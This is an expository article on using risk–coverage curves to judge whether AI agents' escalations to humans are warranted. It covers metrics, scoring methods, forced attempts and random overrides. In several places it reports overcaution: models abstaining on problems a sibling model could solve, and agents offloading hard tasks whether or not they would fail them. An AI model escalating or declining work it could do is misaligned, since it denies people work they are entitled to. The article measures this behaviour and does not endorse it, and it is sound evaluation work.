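# Risk–coverage curves for judging when AI escalations are warranted

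## What a risk–coverage curve measures

A risk–coverage curve is a graph for judging a system that may decline some cases. The horizontal axis shows coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, and the vertical axis shows selective risk, the failure rate among those cases. Engineers first developed the idea for machines that read printed characters, and researchers later applied it to image classifiers. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out whole tasks such as repairing software or settling a refund request. Many agents can escalate a case by handing it to a human or asking for help instead of completing it alone.

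An agent's escalation rate does not show whether it escalated the right tasks. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, would fail four of them if it did them all, and escalates two, for an escalation rate of 20%. If it would have failed both escalated tasks, the eight it keeps contain two failures, and the failure rate on its own work drops from 40% to 25%. If it would have completed both, the eight it keeps contain all four failures, and the rate rises to 50%. If it picks the two at random, the rate stays at 40% on average.

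Differences of this size occur in real systems. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) had a network trained to label ImageNet photographs decline the 40% in which it had the least confidence. They measured confidence either by the network's largest output value or by how much the output varied when random parts of the network were switched off. Because the two measures selected different photographs, the same network mislabelled 10% of those it kept when ranked by largest output value and more than 20% when ranked by variation.

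The failure rate on kept work is also not enough to judge how well an agent escalates. An agent that fails 5% of the tasks it keeps may be choosing its escalations well, or it may fail 5% of all tasks and escalate at random. To tell these cases apart, the owner needs that failure rate, the share of tasks the agent keeps, and the failure rate it would have had with no escalation.

### Definitions

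A case is one unit of work whose outcome someone can check. For case i, write yᵢ = 1 if the agent fails when it handles the case alone and yᵢ = 0 if it succeeds. The score sᵢ is a number that ranks cases from most to least likely to succeed; an agent's stated confidence is the obvious example. The agent keeps a case when its score reaches a threshold t, and escalates it otherwise. Over n cases, with 1[·] equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not:

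coverage: c = (1/n) · Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ t]

selective risk: r(c) = Σ yᵢ · 1[sᵢ ≥ t] / Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ t]

base failure rate: e = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ

The formulas for coverage and selective risk are from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), with different notation. Selective risk estimates the probability that a case goes wrong, given that the agent kept it. Traub and colleagues call such failures "silent" because the score cleared the threshold and nobody received a warning. At full coverage the agent keeps every case, so r(1) = e. Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage because the agent keeps no cases.

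Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, called an operating point. As the threshold drops from above the highest score to below the lowest, the system accepts cases one after another, and the resulting operating points form the curve.

A risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. An agent that states 99% confidence on its easiest task and 90% on its hardest, but fails half of its tasks, is badly overconfident. It still has the same curve as an agent whose stated confidence is accurate, provided that both fail the same tasks and rank them in the same order. Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on this when they used a network's raw output values as scores. The curve requires only a ranking, so these values could be used even though critics objected that they are poor probabilities.

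### A curve built from ten cases

Suppose ten cases, sorted from highest to lowest confidence, have these outcomes: success, success, success, failure, success, success, failure, success, failure, failure. The base failure rate is 4/10. As cases are added in this order, the curve plots the number of failures so far divided by the number of cases so far.

| Cases kept | Outcome of the newest case | Coverage | Failures kept | Selective risk |
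|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | success | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | success | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | failure | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | success | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | success | 0.6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | failure | 0.7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | success | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | failure | 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | failure | 1.0 | 4 | 0.40 |

The curve is jagged because each case counts as either a success or a failure. Adding the k-th case changes selective risk from r to r + (y − r)/k, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A failure therefore raises the curve by (1 − r)/k, and a success lowers it by r/k. Dividing by k makes the steps large on the left and small on the right. The failure in fourth place adds 25 percentage points, while the one in tenth place adds less than 7. More data smooths most of the curve, but its far left is always computed from only a few cases.

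Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, observe that rejecting more cases can lower selective risk but reduces coverage. On a jagged curve, rejecting more cases can also raise selective risk. In this example, an owner who cuts coverage from 0.6 to 0.4 sends two more tasks to a human, and selective risk rises from 0.17 to 0.25 because the agent would have completed both.

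If the agent escalates 20% of its ten cases, its coverage is 0.8. It hands over the ninth and tenth cases, both of which it would have failed. If the owner had set the threshold to escalate half the cases, the agent would have handed over five, of which it would have failed three. The main reason to draw the whole curve is that the same score can work well at one threshold and less well at another.

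### Random and perfect rankings

A selective risk of 0.25 is hard to interpret on its own. Two reference curves provide a comparison, and both can be calculated from the base failure rate alone.

If the agent escalates at random, the cases it keeps are a random sample, so on average they fail at the base rate e. The expected curve is therefore a flat line at height e. The curve from any single random draw will scatter around that line, widely when the agent keeps few cases.

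A perfect ranking places every success ahead of every failure. Successes make up a share 1 − e of all cases, so selective risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − e. Beyond that point only failures are left to let in. The kept cases make up a share c of the total and contain all the successes, so the fraction that succeed is (1 − e)/c and the selective risk is

r(c) = 1 − (1 − e)/c, for c > 1 − e.

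At c = 1 this equals e. In the ten-case example, the perfect curve stays at zero up to coverage 0.6, then rises through 0.14, 0.25 and 0.33 to 0.40. The agent's own curve matches it up to coverage 0.3 and again from 0.8 onwards, so an agent limited to escalating 20% of tasks could not have chosen better ones to escalate. Between those points the agent's curve is higher because the agent ranked a failure fourth, ahead of three tasks that succeeded.

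When the escalation rate exceeds the base failure rate, some escalations are bound to be unnecessary, however good the ranking. In another of Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, an image classifier got about 6.5% of its images wrong when it had to label them all. With a threshold chosen to hold errors to 1%, it labelled 79% of a fresh set of images and got 0.9% of those wrong. These figures imply that it would have mislabelled about 27% of the images it declined. Even a perfect ranking would have reached only 30%, because the classifier declined 21% of the images, far more than it would have got wrong. The score had caught roughly nine in ten of the errors.

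No agent should be expected to reach the perfect curve, because that would require knowing in advance which tasks will fail. Imagine that half of an agent's tasks fail with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.6, and that its score reports these probabilities exactly. The base failure rate is again 0.4. Keeping only the safer half gives a selective risk of 0.2, while the perfect curve is at zero for the same coverage. The agent's estimates are correct, and the remaining risk comes from chance, which no score can predict. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that ordering cases by their true probability of failure is the best available policy, and the result also covers other measures of loss. The policy is best for three aims, which differ only in where the threshold is set: minimising total loss with a fixed penalty per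 rejection, keeping as many cases as possible under a cap on risk, and minimising risk at a required coverage.

The flat line is the more useful reference for a first reading. Every failure falls either among the kept cases or among the escalated ones, so

e = c · r(c) + (1 − c) · q(c),

where q(c) is the share of escalated cases that the agent would have failed. If r(c) lies below e, then q(c) must lie above it: the agent would have done worse on what it handed over than on what it kept. A curve above the flat line means the reverse. The agent is keeping the work it fails and handing over work it could do, and its owner would get better results by turning the ranking upside down. This could happen if an agent raised small doubts about routine tasks while missing the hidden requirement that sank the others. One or two points above the line at the far left are weaker evidence, since a single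 failure at the top of the ranking puts the first point at 1.

An agent's curve can easily fall below the flat line. Most agents fail hard tasks more often than easy ones, so escalating every hard task is usually enough, even if the agent's choices give no information about which of those hard tasks it would have failed.

### Origins in the reject option

The reject option comes from the automation of office paperwork. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), by C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation, dealt with machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and similar documents (reprinted with its 1970 successor in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision in which the machine could name a character or reject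 it. Designers could weight each kind of mistake differently, since reading a four as a nine may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk. When all mistakes counted equally, Chow sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, which amounts to a single point on a risk–coverage curve.

Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described a system's performance by the whole trade-off. The machine rejects a character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold t. With only two possible characters, the best guess is wrong at most half the time, so any threshold above 0.5 rejects nothing. Chow counted errors as a share of all characters, including rejected ones, which is c · r(c) in the notation above. Measured this way, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the threshold there, because characters on the border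 of rejection are wrong with probability t, and rejecting a few more of them removes an average of t errors each. The first rejections therefore remove the most errors, and each further reduction in errors takes more rejections.

The same relation let Chow calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without identifying any errors, which usually took human inspection. The calculation works only if the machine's probabilities are correct, and Chow suggested comparing the calculated curve with a measured one to check the underlying model. Nothing guarantees that an agent's stated confidence is correct, so the curves in this field are computed from observed outcomes.

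The terms "risk" and "coverage" became established with El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They defined coverage and selective risk much as above, though their diagram puts risk on the horizontal axis, and studied which combinations of the two any learning method could achieve. They found that on some problems, a learner that must guarantee zero errors has to reject every input, even when a flawless classifier exists. They also argued for studying the curve rather than any one objective, because it is often hard to decide how heavily to penalize each rejection. Once the curve is known, an owner can pick a point on it by whatever rule suits the application.

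Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. They left the trained network unchanged and used labelled examples to find a threshold that would keep selective risk below a chosen target with high probability. On ImageNet, they counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. They could then guarantee an error of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while still classifying almost 60% of the images.

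### From classifiers to agents

In most of this literature, a case is one input and the output is one label. For an agent, a case is a whole task, which may take hundreds of steps and end in a program that is repaired or still broken. The outcome is judged at the end of the task, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as failure when the agent gets most of it right. Chance also plays a larger part, because many agents will complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. The timing of the confidence score matters too, because an agent has different information before it starts work than it has halfway through, and scores from those two points can give different curves for the same agent.

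In the formula for selective risk, a rejected case drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, but when an agent escalates a case, a person has to handle it. Earlier writers considered this handoff. Geifman and El-Yaniv's motivating example was a self-driving car that alerts its human driver, and *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes medical software that gives guidance on easy cases and passes difficult ones to a clinician. El-Yaniv and Wiener mention a human expert's limited capacity as a reason to fix coverage in advance rather than risk. Selective risk covers only the cases the agent handles itself, and leaves out how long the human takes and how often the human is wrong.

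Agents also tend to record less about their confidence than classifiers do. A classifier gives every input a confidence score, while an agent may just ask for help on some tasks and not on others. NIST, the US standards institute, had the same problem when it tested character-recognition systems. A list of the characters a system rejected gave one point on its curve of errors against rejections, while a file with a confidence value for each character gave the full curve. An agent's escalation log is like the list of rejections and gives only one operating point. The owner can compare that point with the flat line and the perfect curve at the same coverage, but only after learning how the agent would have done on the tasks it escalated.

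## Collecting the data: scores for every case, outcomes for escalated ones

To turn an escalation log into a risk–coverage curve, an evaluator has to give every case a score to rank it by, and add the outcomes the agent would have reached on the cases a human finished.

### Ways to rank the cases

The easiest score to collect is stated confidence. An evaluator asks the agent how likely it is to succeed, or to have succeeded, and sorts the cases by the reply. But agents usually repeat the same few numbers, and cases with equal scores cross the threshold together. If an agent reports 95% on nine tasks in ten and less on the rest, the curve has no point between zero coverage and 0.9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open language models on short factual questions and found that their stated confidence bunched near the top of the scale. Further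 training of one model brought its stated confidence closer to its real accuracy but left it almost useless for ranking answers. Two of the three retrained copies stated 29% confidence for about 99% of answers.

A model's internal probabilities are a finer score, if the developer exposes them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and compared stated confidence with the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and the two measures correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.4. An agent's work seldom comes down to one word whose probability could be used as a score. Moon instead opened a fresh conversation, asked the model whether the finished answer was correct, and took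 the probability it gave to the "correct" option. This method could also suit longer work.

The evaluator can also ignore what the agent reports, run it several times on each case, and rank the cases by the share of runs in which it escalates. This score stays close to the agent's real behaviour, but three runs allow only four different values, and in most cases the agent escalates every time or not at all. *AgentAbstain* (2026) ran two models three times each on 526 tasks, some of which the agent should have declined. GPT-5.5's result differed between runs on 16.2% of the tasks it should have declined and 9.6% of those it should have carried out. Kimi K2.5's result differed on 37.3% and 23.2%, even at the sampling setting meant to remove randomness. Three runs would therefore separate few of GPT-5.5's cases, and an owner who wants a finer ranking needs many more runs.

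An evaluator can also vary the reward for abstaining from run to run. Moon tested a rule, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only if p exceeds t. As the evaluator raises t, a model that follows the rule should abstain more, and the highest t at which it still answers a question becomes that question's score. This is useful because every point on the resulting curve comes from the model's own decisions. The method works only if the model never declines a question at one t and then answers it at a higher one.

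Moon's models did not reliably meet either condition. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 5.5 percentage points. Decisions reversed at least once as t rose on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one model, so those questions have no definite place in a ranking. Wording affected abstention far more than t did. With t at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

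These were small models, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they raised from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Abstention rose with the threshold, though the model was too cautious: when its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for errors made frequent abstention the best policy. Anyone who builds a curve this way should first check that coverage falls as the stated penalty for errors rises, and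 count the times it rises instead.

The remaining source of scores is an outside failure predictor, a separate model trained to recognise work that will turn out wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for content moderation. It combines the moderating model's output probabilities, its stated confidence and its flags for missing evidence or unclear policy into one estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. The system sends a verdict to a human when that estimate falls below a threshold chosen to minimise the combined cost of reviews and missed errors.

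For agents, the predictor can use the record of the run. In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin tracked how an agent's written reasoning moved between broad plans and fine detail, and used the shape of that movement to predict a coding agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is chance. On a set of science olympiad problems, their score also gave a better coverage–accuracy curve than run length did at every operating point. The signal did not carry over to a multiple-choice science test or to traces from another model, Qwen3-30B, so a predictor needs to be validated again whenever the agent or the work changes.

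A monitor can also reach a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything about the run in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, scored runs by task difficulty alone and reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. Such a score is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cannot separate good attempts from bad ones. Monitors that read the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, also found that predictors for coding agents added nothing measurable beyond the difficulty of the issue and the identity of the model.

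A curve drawn from an outside predictor's scores describes the agent and the predictor together. It can help an owner who plans to let the predictor decide which cases to escalate, but it is not evidence about when the agent itself asks for help.

### The agent's real operating point

Scores that come from the agent can mislead in a similar way. A curve drawn from stated confidence shows the risk of keeping every case above a threshold, but the agent may be following some other policy. In the ten-case example, the curve passed through a selective risk of 0.25 at coverage 0.8. Suppose the agent instead escalated the case it ranked third, which it would have completed, and the case it ranked ninth, which it would have failed. The eight cases it keeps then contain three failures, for a selective risk of 0.375, barely better than the 0.4 expected from random escalation.

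The evaluator should plot the agent's actual operating point beside the curve. When the point is above the curve, the vertical gap shows how much extra risk the agent took on at that coverage by not following its own score. The point can also fall below the curve, which means the agent's decisions use information the score leaves out.

Kumaran and colleagues' results for GPT-4o allow a rough comparison of this kind. The model got 36.3% of 1,000 questions wrong when it had to choose an option. The researchers then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. This time GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions and got 30.9% of those wrong, only about five percentage points lower than the error rate expected if it had answered a random selection.

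A threshold on GPT-4o's answer probabilities would probably have done much better than its own decisions about when to abstain. On a separate batch of questions from the same source, those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so they ranked a failure above a success in 10% of pairs. The forced round had 637 successes and 363 failures, which make 231,231 pairs. If the AUROC was also 0.90 there, about 23,100 of those pairs would be in the wrong order. Suppose the 434 highest-ranked questions contained F failures. The remaining questions would then contain 203 + F successes, all ranked below those failures, which makes F · (203 + F) pairs in the wrong order. That product can be at most about 23,100, so F is at most 81, and the threshold would have given a selective risk of 19% or less at the same coverage. GPT-4o did abstain more when its confidence was low, but its decisions followed confidence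 only loosely.

Even one operating point depends on what the evaluator counts as an escalation. In Moon's tests, 12.7% of replies under the plain scoring rule declared an abstention in the first sentence. A language model grader classed another 7.7% as abstentions even though they lacked that declaration. The same ambiguity arises when an agent finishes a task but adds that somebody should check the dates. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether that counts as an escalation, since the choice changes both coverage and selective risk.

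### Escalated cases as missing data

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat the absent outcomes as a missing-data problem of the kind that statisticians meet in surveys and medical studies. Their classifier forms a prediction for an input X, then abstains with probability π(X). Let R = 1 if it abstains and R = 0 if it does not, and let S be the score that its prediction earns. The evaluator sees S only when R = 0. Choe and colleagues define the counterfactual score as

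ψ = E[S],

the average score that the classifier would earn if it could never abstain. When S is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the base failure rate is 1 − ψ.

Two conditions let an evaluator work out ψ from the visible predictions. One is that scores are missing at random: among inputs with the same X, whether the classifier abstains is unrelated to how well it would have done. The other, called positivity, is that every input has at least some small probability ε of getting a prediction, so π(X) ≤ 1 − ε. If both hold, then

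ψ = E[μ₀(X)], where μ₀(x) = E[S | R = 0, X = x].

The evaluator measures performance on each kind of input using the cases the classifier kept, then averages over all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstained.

Choe and colleagues give an example with 100 inputs in two equal groups. The classifier is always right on the first group and keeps all 50 inputs. On the second group it is right 80% of the time, but it abstains on 40 of the 50 inputs, chosen at random. It therefore keeps 60 inputs and gets two wrong, for a selective risk of 3.3%. Because the abstentions were random, the 20% failure rate on the ten inputs it kept from the second group can be used to estimate the rate on the 40 it declined. The base failure rate, with no abstentions, is 10 in 100.

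Suppose instead that the classifier declines all 50 inputs in the harder group. It answers the other 50 and gets none wrong, but the data would look the same whether it would have been right or wrong on all the inputs it declined. The method therefore fails when abstention is deterministic, because no statistical technique can recover how a classifier would have done on inputs it never answers. An agent that escalates every refund above a fixed sum leaves the same gap in the data.

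The same example shows why a base failure rate is not enough to judge the abstentions. Choe and colleagues add a second classifier that is identical except that it is right only 60% of the time on the harder group. Its base failure rate is 20%, twice the first classifier's, so it is worse at the work. But it would have failed on 40% of the inputs it declined, against 20% for the first, so more of its abstentions were warranted. The second classifier therefore scores higher on an earlier measure by Condessa and colleagues, which gives credit for declining inputs that the classifier would have got wrong.

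With more complicated inputs, the evaluator has to estimate μ₀ with a statistical model, and errors in that model bias the result. Choe and colleagues correct for this by comparing the model's predictions with the observed scores, giving more weight to kept cases that resemble those the classifier usually declines. In a simulation with 2,000 inputs and flexible fitting methods, their 95% confidence intervals missed the true value about 5% of the time, as intended, while intervals without the correction missed it 64% to 91% of the time.

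The missing-at-random condition is also harder to meet for agents. An ordinary classifier meets it whenever the test data are new, because the classifier has no access to the right answer when it decides to abstain. An agent's outcome depends on both the task and how the run goes. If an agent escalates when its tests keep crashing, the runs it completes are the ones that went smoothly, and they overstate how well it would have done on the runs it gave up. Repeating a task until the agent finishes it therefore does not show how the escalated attempts would have ended.

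### How much the gap matters

When nothing is known about the escalated cases, arithmetic still limits the base failure rate. Consider an agent with coverage of 0.80 and a selective risk of 0.15. The failures it made on kept work amount to 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 of all cases. The escalated fifth adds somewhere between nothing, if the agent would have completed every case, and 0.20, if it would have failed every one. So

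0.12 ≤ e ≤ 0.32.

In general, the base failure rate lies between c · r(c) and c · r(c) + (1 − c), a range as wide as the escalation rate. The base failure rate is therefore uncertain by 2 percentage points for an agent that escalates 2% of its work, and by 50 points for one that escalates half.

If the base rate is 0.12, every escalation was unnecessary, and the agent did worse than random escalation because its selective risk of 0.15 is above the base rate. If the base rate is 0.32, every escalation was warranted. The agent did as well as random escalation if 15% of the escalated cases would have failed, the same rate as in the cases it kept. More logs of the same kind cannot show which base rate is correct, because they record outcomes only for the cases the agent kept.

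### Forced attempts and random overrides

The direct remedy is to make the agent finish the escalated cases somewhere its actions have no consequences. An evaluator can remove the option to escalate, or tell the agent to complete the task despite any doubts, and grade the result. Moon got an answer for every question by using a prompt that told the models never to abstain. An evaluator can also get the same data without a second run by having the model make its prediction before it decides whether to hand the case over, as in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026).

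Sometimes the agent cannot be made to finish an escalated case, for example because training has given it a strong habit of abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used a sibling model instead. It trained versions of one model with different penalties for wrong answers, then gave the problems that the cautious versions had declined to the version with no penalty. On a set of mathematics problems, that sibling solved a third of the problems declined under a penalty of 1 and 75.2% of those declined under a penalty of 10, so many of the most cautious model's abstentions look unnecessary. The comparison is indirect, because different training may have left the sibling able to solve problems that the cautious model would have failed.

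Test tasks also differ from live work, so an owner who wants to measure the failure rate of escalated cases in deployment can override a random share of escalations. When the agent tries to hand over a case, software draws a random number and, say, one time in ten makes the agent continue alone. This satisfies both of Choe and colleagues' conditions, because every escalated case has a known chance of producing an outcome and the draw doesn't depend on how the run was going. They suggest a similar arrangement for audits, where the evaluator and the vendor would agree on a minimum chance that the classifier answers any given input.

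Suppose the agent in the last example receives 5,000 tasks and escalates 1,000. The owner overrides 100 of these at random, and the agent fails 30. The estimated escalated failure rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

or about nine percentage points either way. The base failure rate is then 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.18, and the range of possible values shrinks from 0.12–0.32 to roughly 0.16–0.20. The agent is escalating better than at random, because even the low end of the margin, 21%, is above the 15% it fails on its own work. It would also have completed about 70% of the cases it handed over.

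Halving the margin of error takes four times as many overrides, which means 4,000 escalations when one in ten is overridden. If every case has a score, the owner can also use the results to draw the curve to the right of the agent's present operating point and see what would happen if the agent escalated less. Each overridden case stands for ten escalated ones, so it counts ten times in the sums for coverage and selective risk.

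The escalations to override have to be chosen at random. If staff choose them, they will tend to pick the ones that look safe, and the estimated failure rate will be too low. An owner can use different override rates for different kinds of task, as long as the log records the rate and each result is weighted to account for it.

### What a forced attempt can get wrong

Overrides on live work cause real failures, 30 of them in the example above. A misfiled support ticket may be tolerable, but a deleted database or a wrong drug dose is not. The owner can run risky cases in a copy of the system, or let the agent prepare an action that a human must approve before it takes effect. Where neither is possible, the owner has to leave those cases out of the draw, and the bounds still apply to them. If a quarter of the escalations are too dangerous to override, they make up 5% of all tasks in this example,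 which leaves the base failure rate uncertain by five percentage points, plus any sampling error.

Grading only the final output can count failed runs as successes. An agent may escalate because an instruction is ambiguous or an approval is missing. If made to continue, it may guess the instruction or skip the approval and still pass the final check. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proves that keeping visible errors in final answers below a limit does not limit failures earlier in the run, such as a wrong result from a tool or a claim that the retrieved documents do not support. The missed failures are runs that the system accepts because the final answer looks right, even though earlier steps were wrong. If ten of the 70 apparent successes in the override example were such failures, the true failure rate for escalated cases would be 40%. This grading error makes warranted escalations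 look needless, and it is likely to be worst for agents that ask about permission or missing information.

The agent may also behave differently because it is being forced to continue. When Kumaran and colleagues added the option to abstain, the answer GPT-4o had chosen in the forced round remained its leading answer on only 82% of questions. For the rest, the forced answer is poor evidence of what the model would have said if it had chosen to answer. Moon found that such changes can alter a conclusion. At the same coverage, the models declined 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than a ranking by their own after-the-fact checks would have, but two other ways of handling answers that changed between prompts gave 1.3 and 14.8. An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting the agent work normally until it tries to escalate, then telling it to continue, so that the forced part of the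 run starts from the state in which the agent tried to escalate.

The outcome of a forced attempt can also vary from run to run. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. An average over many forced attempts is still a fair estimate of the failure rate on escalated cases, but the result of a single attempt does not prove whether a particular escalation was warranted.

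### Replaying saved runs

If escalation comes after the work is done, an evaluator can plot the whole risk–coverage curve from one set of complete runs with scores and outcomes. Each run has already succeeded or failed, and the threshold only determines whether the agent delivers the result or passes the case to a human. Moving the threshold therefore changes which runs count as kept but doesn't change any run's outcome.

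Opoku and Banahene use saved runs in this way to choose a threshold before deployment. Their rule accepts as many runs as possible while keeping (accepted failures + 1) / (total runs + 1) at or below a target. With 199 saved runs and a target of 5%, the threshold can let through at most nine failures. The target caps failures as a share of all runs, including escalated ones, so selective risk can be higher. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the saved ones, and it weakens when the tools or users' requests change.

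Replay fails when the agent asks a question in the middle of a task and then carries on. Suppose it stops at step 12 to ask which of two customer accounts to update, and a human answers. Everything after step 12 depends on that answer. If a different threshold had changed whether the agent asked, the saved run would not show what the agent would have done instead. Replay still works for a silent monitor that watches a run and can permanently hand the whole case to a human, if the evaluator let every saved run finish. The monitor does not affect the kept runs, so their selective risk can still be calculated.

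Waiting until the end of a run also gives better scores. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that signs of failure become clearer later in a run. But the owner pays for the agent's full attempt even when a human then redoes the work, and the agent may already have taken an irreversible step.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show that a predictor can score well on saved runs and still lower an agent's success rate when a system acts on its predictions mid-run. They trained a small language model to predict, step by step, whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent that it was likely to fail. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing and retrying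 cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. The predictor's AUROC on that agent was 0.897, somewhat lower but still a score most evaluators would welcome. The same intervention made no difference for an agent built on GLM-4.7.

The losses came from interrupting work that was going well. Nearly all of them followed an intervention at the very start of a task that the agent would otherwise have solved at once. After a single undo, an agent often dropped a correct answer, began needless searches and triggered further interventions. Vasudev and colleagues describe the balance with two rates. The recovery rate ρ is the share of would-be failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate δ is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. With base failure rate e, the change in the success rate is

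e · ρ − (1 − e) · δ,

which is positive only when e exceeds δ / (ρ + δ). On a household simulation where one agent failed about 89% of tasks, a 50-task pilot gave ρ of about 12% and δ of about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the intervention did help a little, by 2.8 points with the warning in the full test. Better prediction would not have rescued the MiniMax agent. Even if the system had undone actions only in runs that were going to fail, the researchers estimated that success would have risen from 64% to just 68%.

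None of these interventions handed the case to a human, and a useful reply from a person may disrupt an agent much less than an unexplained undo. But the experiment shows that neither ρ nor δ can be determined from a predictor's AUROC or from a curve built from runs without interventions. For an agent that asks questions mid-task, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with asking enabled and disabled, and count how many outcomes change in each direction.

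## Separating escalation that follows failure risk from escalation that follows difficulty

Once forced attempts have shown how an agent would have done on the cases it escalated, an evaluator can check whether it was escalating based on failure risk or difficulty. An agent that escalates the tasks it would fail and one that escalates whatever looks hard can both end up with fewer failures on the tasks they keep. Here, offloading means escalating tasks because they are hard or long, whether or not the agent would have failed them.

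Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, 50 routine and 50 hard. Working alone, it would fail 5 of the routine tasks and 25 of the hard ones, a base failure rate of 0.30. Four policies each escalate 20 tasks. A random policy escalates about ten from each group. An offloading policy escalates 20 hard tasks without regard to which of them the agent would fail. A risk-tracking policy escalates 17 hard tasks, 15 of which the agent would have failed, and 3 routine tasks, all of which it would have failed. A policy with a perfect ranking escalates only tasks the agent would have failed.

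| Policy | Hard tasks escalated | Routine tasks escalated | Failures caught | Escalated failure rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 10 | 6 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Offloading | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Risk-tracking | 17 | 3 | 18 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Perfect | any mix | any mix | 20 | 100% | 0.125 |

Offloading lowers selective risk from 0.30 to 0.25 without any information about which hard tasks will fail. If the agent keeps escalating hard tasks at random, its selective risk is 0.5 − 0.2/c for coverage c between 0.5 and 1, which reaches 0.10 once it has escalated every hard task. An evaluator who saw only that curve, with risk falling by two-thirds, could easily conclude that the agent recognises its own failures.

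### The escalated failure rate

Solving the earlier equation e = c · r + (1 − c) · q for the escalated failure rate q gives

q = (e − c · r) / (1 − c).

For the risk-tracking agent, that is (0.30 − 0.80 × 0.15) / 0.20 = 0.90. Subtracting e from both sides gives

q − e = (e − r) · c / (1 − c).

Since c / (1 − c) is positive, q exceeds e exactly when r is below e.

The factor c / (1 − c) matters when an agent escalates rarely. At coverage 0.80 it equals 4, so for every point that selective risk is below the base rate, the escalated failure rate is four points above it. At coverage 0.95 it equals 19. If an agent escalated five of the 100 tasks and would have failed all five, its selective risk would fall only from 0.30 to 0.263. That drop looks negligible on the graph, even though no agent could have chosen five better tasks to escalate.

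### The marginal failure rate

The escalated failure rate is an average, so it can be high even when the last escalations are unnecessary. Suppose an AI ranks the 100 tasks perfectly by failure risk and escalates the top 40. The escalated failure rate is 75% because the first 30 escalations catch all 30 failures, but the last ten catch none.

To judge the last escalations, the evaluator needs the failure rate of cases right at the threshold. Let g(c) = c · r(c), which is the number of kept failures as a share of all cases. Traub and colleagues call this quantity generalized risk. If coverage rises from c to c + Δ, the agent keeps an extra share Δ of the cases, and g rises by the share that are both newly kept and failures. Dividing the second by the first and letting Δ shrink gives the marginal failure rate:

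m(c) = dg/dc = r(c) + c · r′(c).

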